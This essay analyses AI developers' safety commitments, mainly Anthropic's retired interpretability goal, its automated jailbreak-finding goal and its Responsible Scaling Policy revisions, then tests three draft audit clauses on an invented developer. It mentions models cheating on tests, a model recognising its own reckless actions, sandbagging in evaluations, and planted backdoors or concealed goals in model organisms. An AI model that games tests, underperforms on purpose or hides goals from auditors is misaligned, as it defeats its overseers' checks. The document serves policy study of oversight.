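Anthropic planned to keep the public version of the Constitution up to date and to check a sample of its training data against the Constitution. It also planned systematic alignment assessments, in which researchers look for tendencies that a model's developers did not intend. These assessments would use interpretability to try to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic would also look thoroughly for flaws in its own arguments that its models were well aligned, probably by checking whether its assessments detected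 deliberately misaligned models.

The aim was well chosen, because a developer that looks inside its models should want to know whether this reveals anything that testing from outside would miss. The results of the AuditBench experiments described earlier were mixed on this question. Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of its assessment plan but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It warned that it might not finish analyzing a new frontier model's internals before releasing the model.

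Anthropic reported on the goal on 19 October, saying that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments with model organisms, though not as extensively as it had intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would do most for alignment.

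This does not answer the question Anthropic set itself. Suppose transcripts already show that a model cheats on programming tests, and researchers then find an internal feature associated with cheating. The feature belongs in the system card, but the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without it. Now suppose the transcripts appear to show no cheating, and the feature leads the researchers to cheating they had overlooked. Interpretability is an important part of the work in both cases, but it adds to the behavioural evidence only in the second.

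Anthropic may well have had cases of the second kind. For example, the internal signs mentioned earlier that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive might not have been apparent from its output. But the October report doesn't mention this or any other example, or state whether Anthropic met the interpretability part of the goal.

In the same update, Anthropic answered a similar question about its training data. It had checked a sample of the data against the Constitution and found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. A later re-run found nothing either. Anthropic reported this unflattering result clearly. If it had included an equally clear sentence about interpretability, readers would have known whether the goal had been met. Thorough testing with model organisms could have supplied the evidence,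 but Anthropic admitted that this work had fallen short.

### The red-teaming goal

On the same day, Anthropic reported on a goal to find jailbreaks more effectively. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, focusing on the classifiers that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had moderate confidence in this goal too. It would judge success by reporting whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

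Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with human submissions to bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison paired eight bounty questions with each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

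Neither goal included a numerical target, and "more substantial in aggregate" is itself an open standard. But in the red-teaming goal, Anthropic said whom its method had to match and promised a report comparing the two. If the system had lost ten of the 24 comparisons, Anthropic would have had to report that or leave an obvious gap. The interpretability goal also included a comparison, with behavioural methods, but Anthropic had not said how it would compare them.

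The red-teaming result is still open to criticism. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison was only for biological ones. Eight questions is a small number. Anthropic has not yet explained how it judged one jailbreak better than another, though it plans to publish more. Critics can raise these objections because the claim is specific. They would find much less to dispute in the statement that interpretability has become important.

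The wording may not fully explain the difference. Testing whether a jailbreak works is far easier than judging whether researchers have learned something new from a model's activations, and Anthropic might have written a more precise interpretability test if it had known of one. These are also only two goals, set and graded by one company. Anthropic's other completed goals add a little evidence.

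| Goal | Due | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Complete the first phase of a prototype for extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Substantive parts "broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
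| Match the bug bounties at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired |

On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the security prototype was due, Anthropic publicly postponed it by four and a half months. It explained that it was putting the staff and resources into other security work, and that it had come to doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Readers could see the decision, even if they disagreed with it.

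Anthropic promises in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept this promise when it retired the interpretability goal, because it gave a different reason and did not say how close it had come to achieving the goal. The Roadmap's alignment section now has no dated goal, only a plan to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new version.

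### A promise that summarises another promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) still mentions interpretability. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's plans for when AI greatly accelerates AI research include systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability".

However, that line appears in a column that, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The detailed version of this commitment was the Roadmap goal, so since 19 October the policy has summarised a goal that Anthropic has retired. An employee might reasonably argue that "we will" still commits Anthropic to the work, though a colleague could reply that, given the footnote, the line alone commits it to nothing. The Roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by that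 stage, but does not mention interpretability there.

The question became practical three weeks later, when Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document filed on 10 November that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A week earlier, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the new determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

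The policy allows this, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the required doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner gives a good reason for counting expectations: by the time benchmarks show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened, so a company that waited for them would act too late. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions.

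METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models were to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models posed a low catastrophic risk on 15 July, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

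The day before the November filing, Anthropic published a system card saying that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements in the filing and the system card can both be true, because the company's overall pace can meet the threshold even if no single model does. But the compulsory outside review described earlier applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore say that the threshold had been met while leaving it unclear whether the review was now due. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

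### What happened to the precise terms

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, contained many precise requirements. Anthropic has since removed or softened a good number of them and added new ones. The table lists the main changes.

| Version | What became looser | What became tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The sixfold safety buffer and the figure of 1 per cent of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities were dropped; the testing interval went from three months to six | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
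| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | The pledge to pause and the duty to write an "affirmative case" were dropped | Regular risk reports; the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
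| 3.2 (April 2026) | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public report |

Most of the 2024 changes followed a review in which Anthropic found four shortfalls in its first year under the policy. The section on who decides described two: evaluations that finished three days late and tests that were not designed to establish the buffer. Third, testers replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy with ones they considered better, although one reading of the policy required them to amend it first. Fourth, some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.

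The weak evaluations are potentially the most serious of the four, since a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It could identify and report a three-day delay in testing only because the policy specified three months rather than "regularly".

Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of whether it followed them. Readers can argue about whether the old rules were badly designed or merely inconvenient, because Anthropic published the old rules, where it fell short of them, and the new rules.

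The change in May 2025 was smaller, but it reduced the range of attackers the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models already did not cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote to extend this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

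Anthropic said it was mainly worried about many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they did not much affect the risk. If the policy had promised only "appropriate" protection against insiders, Anthropic could have reached the same view without amending the policy or explaining itself.

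The July 2026 revision narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Its reason was that there would be a strong argument that progress would continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. The reasoning is coherent, but the revision also means that the company would owe stronger safeguards in fewer situations.

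Most of the additions since February 2026 concern reporting and review, while the biggest cuts are to what Anthropic must achieve before it goes ahead. This fits the earlier observation that precise rules are much easier to write for process than for results. A company may also find it easier to accept a duty to explain what it did than one that could stop it from acting.

### The pause pledge and the affirmative case

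Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". That implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

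The same revision dropped the requirement for an affirmative case, a change that gets less attention but matters more for interpretability. The old policy would have required Anthropic to produce this document when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Evidence from inside a model would be especially useful here, because behavioural results alone would be suspect.

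On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and removed the duty to write an affirmative case. Anthropic instead recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument", the open wording discussed in the case for standards.

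*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as one of Anthropic's two main reasons for the rewrite. (The views are theirs, not GovAI's.) The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, and Anthropic argues that if it alone slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

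The other reason is that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, a company has an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed it. The old policy set strict consequences, but Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had reached the threshold, partly on subjective evidence. A drafter who attaches a severe consequence to a vague trigger should expect pressure to interpret the trigger so that it isn't met.

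The events of November are consistent with this. Once a declaration could no longer lead to a pause, Anthropic declared that it had met a higher threshold than the one it had struggled to rule out in February. But this is a single case, and a company selling shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. The models had also become much more capable by then.

Williams and Freund also point out that the pause pledge had always had an exception. The 2023 policy limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened it considerably. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would also have to make the case to the US government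 for regulation.

Many people seem to have missed the exception. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, although the company had always been able to revise the policy. One commenter there recalled that Anthropic employees had described the RSP in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and whether it had benefited from people's reactions to them.

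These complaints are partly about what employees said rather than what the policy said, but they also show a weakness in precise pledges. People remember and repeat the firm sentence, even though what the company can do depends on an exception written in much looser terms. Whether another developer's protections are "equivalent" is as open to interpretation as whether understanding is "sufficient".

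Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a promise to pause would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They doubted that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would provoke a similar response. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

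Their view became more favourable as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the pledge and later relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. They preferred a company that was honest about what it would do. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and the risk reports would cover models that Anthropic used only internally. They also thought the Roadmap made the company's progress easier to judge.

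Williams and Freund published this assessment before the interpretability goal came due. They noted that Anthropic would set its own goals and judge its own progress, and suggested firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. The alignment goal has been retired and not yet replaced, so the Roadmap now makes up for less of what the rewrite removed than it did in March. A staffing commitment would have helped because outsiders could have checked it even if the research had gone badly.

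### What replaced the pledge to pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has built, or will soon build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It will then match those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can.

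Both promises depend on facts about other companies' secret work. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders will know even less, so they would find it very hard to show that Anthropic should have delayed and did not.

The company has since slowed down, though neither promise required it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

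A 14-day wait is a precise rule. An evaluator inside the company could check it by comparing two dates, provided everyone agreed on what counts as using one model to improve another. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended in the same announcement. The training delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so its length depends on the company's own judgement.

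In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls these and other measures first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. He also writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development.

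Anthropic delayed without any public obligation to do so, which complicates the simple account that it dropped a firm promise and then behaved worse. But people deciding whether to rely on a company need to know what it will do when it has more to lose by waiting, and they can learn little about that from a voluntary delay.

### Other developers

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks similar to the RSP, many of them modelled on it. Before Anthropic's rewrite, at least two of these companies had already made some of their protections depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety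 Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These exceptions make the frameworks less certain than their lists of thresholds suggest. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment is therefore valuable, because it requires the company to announce a change it could otherwise make quietly.

Companies' commitments to governments were often vaguer. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included investing in the security of their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. They earned just over half of the available points on average, but only 17 per cent for weight security. A low score might mean that a company had neglected security or only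 that it had not disclosed its work, and the commitment did not specify any evidence that would distinguish the two.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, which anyone could check by looking for the documents. Judging whether the published frameworks were good enough was much harder, because the companies had kept considerable freedom over their content.

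### When failure is visible

Companies loosened precise promises as well as vague ones, but precision made the loosening easier to see. Anyone can compare two versions of the RSP, find the sentence that changed, and judge the reason for the change. Anthropic also retired the interpretability goal openly, in a dated public log, but readers of that log cannot tell whether Anthropic had met the goal. There was no agreed result that would have counted as failure, so Anthropic could retire the goal without visibly breaking a promise.

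A company that publishes its policy may still not be open about how it applies it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page of the company's decision that it had met its research threshold. Investors reading a long legal filing learned of it first. The amended filing also dropped an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and a reader would notice the deletion only by comparing the versions.

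Loosening a commitment publicly may offer little protection if the company carries on anyway. Nobody could make Anthropic restore the pause pledge, and criticism did not persuade the company to do so. The changelog mainly benefits others, such as a legislature, which can learn from it which requirements Anthropic found unworkable and why, and decide for itself which ones to put into law.

A vague goal may also be useful inside a company. Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that a public goal makes it easier to get different teams to cooperate and prioritize the work. All of Anthropic's recent system cards include interpretability evidence, and the goal may have contributed to that. It is hard to know how much, because Anthropic wrote when it set the goal that its practices were already fairly similar.

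Anthropic could have kept that benefit and still given the public an answer, without choosing a pass mark that nobody could justify. It could have promised that by 1 October two of its teams would assess the same model organisms, with only one team seeing the models' internals, and that it would publish both teams' findings. If the team with access had found nothing the other team missed, the goal would have failed, and everyone would have learned something about the methods.

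## Three draft clauses applied to one model

Before anyone trains the model, a clause meant to bind a developer has to close gaps like those in Anthropic's retired interpretability goal.

### What a clause has to settle

A binding clause settles seven things:

1. What triggers it, such as release or internal use.
2. What someone must understand, such as a single answer or a hidden goal.
3. What evidence counts, and whether any of it must come from inside the model.
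4. The pass mark, which may be a number or a word such as "materially".
5. Who decides whether the developer has reached it.
6. What follows from failure, including what the developer may do while it waits for a decision.
7. Who may change the text. A developer that can amend its own duty can escape it without breaking it.

The three drafts below are illustrations, not anyone's proposal. In each, "deploy" means to make a model available outside the company, and the Reviewer is a public body that the developer neither chose nor pays.

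Draft A is a rule:

> No developer may deploy a frontier model until an outside team with access to internals has found the planted defect in at least 18 of 20 model organisms. The Reviewer shall appoint the team and certify the count. Only the legislature may amend this section.

Draft B is a standard:

> A developer that deploys a frontier model must satisfy the Reviewer that evidence from the model's internals adds materially to behavioural evidence that the model has no backdoor, concealed goal or disposition to deceive users. If the developer fails, the Reviewer may order it to withdraw the model. The Reviewer must publish its reasons. Only the legislature may amend this section.

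Draft C is a standard with a test inside it:

> The duty in Draft B applies, but no developer may deploy a model until the Reviewer decides that the developer meets it. If the developer has passed the test in Draft A, the Reviewer shall presume that the developer meets the duty, unless evidence shows otherwise. The test expires after one year unless the Reviewer renews it, with or without changes. Only the legislature may amend the rest of this section.

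Draft C creates a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the Reviewer must accept until someone produces good enough evidence against it. This is weaker than a safe harbour, which would protect the developer whatever the evidence showed. It is stronger than the protection California gives developers under SB 813, one of the two auditing bills mentioned earlier, which became law in September 2026. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which adds that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. A presumption at least gives the Reviewer a starting point. It also resembles one remedy for the faults of rules suggested in Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995), which is to let officials and citizens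 soften their hard edges.

### What 18 out of 20 shows

The pass mark in Draft A looks like a demand for a method that finds 90 per cent of defects. With only 20 attempts, though, luck matters a great deal. If a method finds each defect with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 18, 19 and 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 20. For a method that truly finds 80 per cent of defects, the three terms are 0.137, 0.058 and 0.012, so it passes about 21 per cent of the time.

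| Share of defects the method truly finds | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 58 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 92 per cent |

A very good method, one that finds 95 per cent, therefore fails about 8 per cent of the time, while a method that finds exactly 90 per cent fails almost a third of the time.

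The choice of test models can affect whether a tool passes more than luck does. The best tool in the AuditBench experiments found 58 per cent of defects overall but 86.6 per cent in the easiest group of models. It would pass Draft A about once in 500 attempts at the overall rate and about half the time at the higher rate.

The Reviewer sees only the score and has to infer the method's detection rate from it. A method with detection rate p finds all 20 defects with probability p^20, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.86. A score of 20 out of 20 therefore shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the method finds at least about 86 per cent of such defects. For 18 out of 20, that lower bound falls to about 72 per cent.

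Officials could easily miss this, because the usual formula for a margin of error gives a perfect score a margin of zero, even when the score rests on only 20 successes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this flaw in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They consider the exact method behind the 86 per cent figure somewhat too cautious, but one of the alternatives they recommend raises the figure only to about 87 per cent.

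Bowyer and colleagues also warn about test questions that come in clusters. Suppose the 20 model organisms contain only five different defects, each planted in four models, and a team that can find a defect in one model can find it in all four. The test then amounts to five attempts, and the team must succeed at all of them, because missing one defect would leave it with 16. The 80 per cent method passes 33 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent method fails 23 per cent of the time. Clustering makes both kinds of mistake more common under the same "18 of 20" rule.

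Retakes also weaken the test. A developer whose method finds 80 per cent has an even chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh models. Draft A does not limit attempts, so a developer could keep trying until it passed and report only that attempt.

A larger test would reduce the effect of luck. With 100 different defects and a pass mark of 90, the 80 per cent method would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent method would fail about 1 per cent of the time. But somebody would have to invent and plant 100 defects, and keep them secret. Real games have been much smaller. The game on deliberate underperformance discussed earlier had ten model organisms and one team of auditors, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) says that this did not allow detection rates to be estimated.

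### Why false alarms need their own limit

Like AuditBench, Draft A does not penalise wrong guesses, so a team could pass by submitting the same long list of suspected defects for all 20 models. The test needs some models without a planted defect and a limit on how many of them the team may wrongly report as defective.

The cap has to be separate from the detection score because the two mistakes do different harm. A missed defect may put a dangerous model into use, while a false alarm delays a sound one. Frequent false alarms also give a developer in a hurry a reasonable basis for ignoring true ones. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 models contain a hidden goal. A method that catches 90 per cent of them raises 18 true alarms, but if it also flags 30 per cent of the sound models, it raises 24 false ones, so most of its alarms are wrong.

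Luck affects a cap on false alarms just as it affects the pass mark. If the test added 20 clean models and allowed two false alarms, a method that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still stay within the cap 21 per cent of the time.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their models' existing quirks before planting defects, so an auditor could report a real problem and still be marked wrong. Even a "clean" model is only one without a planted defect. Internal tools can also create false leads. One tool in that study altered activations to make models more honest, but the models then often produced false confessions of misalignment. The rule should therefore have a second team check each disputed report before it counts against the auditors.

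### Larkfield under the rule

Larkfield, an invented developer, has finished a model called Larkfield 4. An outside team uses a method that finds 18 of 20 planted defects. Larkfield then runs the same method on Larkfield 4 and finds no defects. Unknown to everyone, the method would find 90 per cent of the planted defects but only 40 per cent of natural ones. A rival plans to release its own model in ten days. Four months later, Larkfield will replace Larkfield 4 with Larkfield 5, which has a different architecture.

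If 20 of every 100 models like Larkfield 4 have a hidden goal, the company's clean result seems to lower the chance that Larkfield 4 has one to about 2 per cent. With the method's true detection rate for natural defects, the chance falls only to about 13 per cent.

Under Draft A, Larkfield may deploy at once because the team found 18 defects. The Reviewer can only certify the count, even if it strongly suspects that the defects were too easy. Draft A would have been at its strongest if the team had found 17, because Larkfield could not have released the model, however close its rival was, and the Reviewer could not have made an exception.

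Draft A has two gaps that are easy to close once a drafter notices them. It requires a team to find defects in model organisms, but it does not require anyone to use the method on the model that the public will receive. Larkfield searched its own model voluntarily. The draft also gives the team access to internals but does not require the team to use it, so auditors could earn the full score just by chatting with the models.

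It is much harder to regulate how difficult the defects are to detect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used several training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. It adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' behaviour. Activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. A developer that trained its defects in directly could therefore face an easier test, even if the defects were no milder.

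A poorly made organism can also be too hard a test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a model to have one defect often damaged its general abilities. One interpretability tool tended to recover the planted behaviour better from organisms that stayed close to the original model. The paper recommends checking that an organism reliably shows its defect, is as capable as the original model, and shows no obvious traces of the extra training in its writing or activations. Draft A could require these checks and a mixture of training methods, but the doubt about natural defects would remain.

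Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing an altered model with the original they had made it from. The people who build a model organism have that original, but an auditor of Larkfield 4 may have nothing comparable, because no version exists that is the same except for the hidden goal. Unless the rule forbids the comparison, a team can pass by using a method on model organisms that nobody could use on the real model.

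Under Draft A, the company can rely on its old result for Larkfield 5, because the clause bars deployment "until" a team has passed the test, and one already has. Yet when Szablewski and colleagues repeated their work on a second base model, the training methods that produced the most readable models sometimes changed. They advise retesting a technique before assuming that it works on another base model. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, but the result gives no reason to think that a frontier developer could safely skip the retest.

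The legislature could require a new test after every change of architecture, but it would then have to define such a change. Replacing the way information moves between words should probably count, while adding a few layers probably should not. A workable definition might cover only changes that require auditors to retrain or rebuild their tools.

The main drawback of Draft A is the work its test requires. If two people need a week to examine each of 40 models, including 20 clean ones, the test takes 80 person-weeks, not counting the work of building the models. The advantage is that Larkfield knows from the start what it has to do.

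### Larkfield under the standard

Under Draft B, the Reviewer can ask what the access to internals contributed. It has a second team examine the same 20 organisms using only behavioural methods, and this team finds 17 defects, one fewer than the team with access. That difference could easily be luck, so the Reviewer compares the defects each team found. Both teams found 15 of the same defects. The team with access found three that the other missed, all of them concealed goals, and missed two that the other found. A reasonable reviewer might call that a material addition, since concealed goals are among the traits the draft names. If the three had instead been habits of flattering users, the reviewer might have decided otherwise.

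The Reviewer can also question whether the organisms were a hard enough test. It commissions six more, trained in ways that leave fewer traces, and the team finds the defect in only two, which makes Larkfield's argument look much weaker. This evidence would not have counted under Draft A.

The Reviewer needs eight weeks to do all this, and the rival will launch in ten days. Draft B applies to a developer that deploys a model and lets the Reviewer order a withdrawal, but it does not require the developer to wait for the Reviewer's decision before deploying, so Larkfield releases the model on the ninth day. By the time the Reviewer decides, hospitals and banks have built products on Larkfield 4, and withdrawing it would hurt people who did nothing wrong. Like the regulator facing a developer that had not prepared for an audit, the Reviewer may conclude in good faith that accepting the argument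 with conditions would do less harm.

The word "adds" creates a less obvious loophole in Draft B. The clause compares internal evidence with behavioural evidence, so a developer can make its interpretability work look more valuable by doing its behavioural testing badly. The Reviewer should therefore choose the behavioural team and make sure it has good tools and enough time.

Draft B handles Larkfield 5 better than the rule does, because the duty applies to each model the company deploys. Larkfield has to produce evidence about the new architecture and cannot rely on the old result alone. It also has to pay for a second round of expert argument without knowing how much will be enough, although the Reviewer's published reasons for its first decision should reduce that uncertainty.

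### Larkfield under the combined clause

Draft C would keep Larkfield 4 off the market during those eight weeks, because Larkfield has no right to release the model without the Reviewer's decision. The rival's launch gives Larkfield a reason to press the Reviewer to decide quickly. Larkfield will say that it passed the test, that the law presumes compliance, and that the Reviewer can approve the model today.

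The Reviewer needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and the trial with six harder organisms is decisive. If a method found 90 per cent of defects, it would find two or fewer out of six only about once in 800 trials, provided the six defects were unrelated. A small test can therefore be very good at showing that a method is not good, even though it is poor at proving that one is. A rebuttable presumption is more practical than it may sound, because the Reviewer can overturn it without repeating the whole examination.

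If the Reviewer has no budget for the six organisms, the presumption will decide most cases, and Draft C will work like Draft A with an added signature requirement. The clause should let the Reviewer order such a trial at the developer's expense. It should also specify how strong the contrary evidence has to be, since "unless evidence shows otherwise" leaves Larkfield free to argue that six models are too few.

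Another weakness is that the presumption survives a change of architecture. Larkfield passed the test four months before it finished Larkfield 5, so the presumption still helps it, and the annual expiry may be eight months away. The Reviewer could treat the new architecture as a reason for doubt, but limiting the presumption to the architecture the team tested would be simpler.

Annual expiry is more useful against a test that has become outdated, for instance because developers have learned what kinds of defect to expect. If the Reviewer fails to renew the test, developers lose their shortcut and have to meet the standard in full, so they have a reason to help renew it.

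Draft C is the most expensive of the three. Larkfield pays for a test and a review, and then waits. If Larkfield 4 is sound, the public waits eight weeks without any benefit, and a competitor outside the law's reach may take Larkfield's customers. Draft C also sets no deadline, so the Reviewer could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. Larkfield should be able to demand a written decision by a fixed date and appeal that decision, but a missed date should not count as approval.

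### When Larkfield is its own reviewer

Now replace the Reviewer in each draft with Larkfield itself, as a voluntary policy might.

Draft A would be weakened least if Larkfield appointed the outside team and certified the count. Larkfield could choose easy organisms or leave out failed attempts, but 18 out of 20 would still be a factual claim. If the company had to register each attempt beforehand and release the organisms afterwards, other researchers could repeat the test and show whether the count was wrong.

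Under Draft B, Larkfield has to satisfy itself that its internal evidence adds something material, with a rival's launch ten days away. It would probably cite only the three concealed goals, and it might sincerely believe they were enough. The only clear breach would be to keep a model in use without having reached any view.

Draft C weakens the most. The bar on deployment lasts only until Larkfield decides, which could take an afternoon. Nobody commissions the six harder organisms, because only Larkfield can rebut the presumption and Larkfield benefits from it. Larkfield also renews the test each year and may change it. Draft C was the strictest draft under an independent reviewer, but it now requires hardly more than Draft B and gives the company an official-looking test result to cite.

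Anthropic's policy is closer to this version of Draft B than to either of the others, because two executives both judge the risk assessment and propose changes to the text. The company recognises part of the problem. It says it should not use outside review teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. It also says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board and trust consider a report, and may later require this.

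California has gone further for professional auditors. AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, bars them from evaluating their own earlier work and from taking on an audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, as Mondaq explains. Larkfield would fail both tests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said the industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. However, neither law requires developers to have an audit, so a company may still review itself under a voluntary policy.

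A drafter who cannot get an independent reviewer should therefore prefer a version of Draft A that caps false alarms, requires every attempt to be recorded, and has outsiders choose the model organisms. It would catch less than Draft C could if applied well, but Larkfield could not pass it just by believing its own case.
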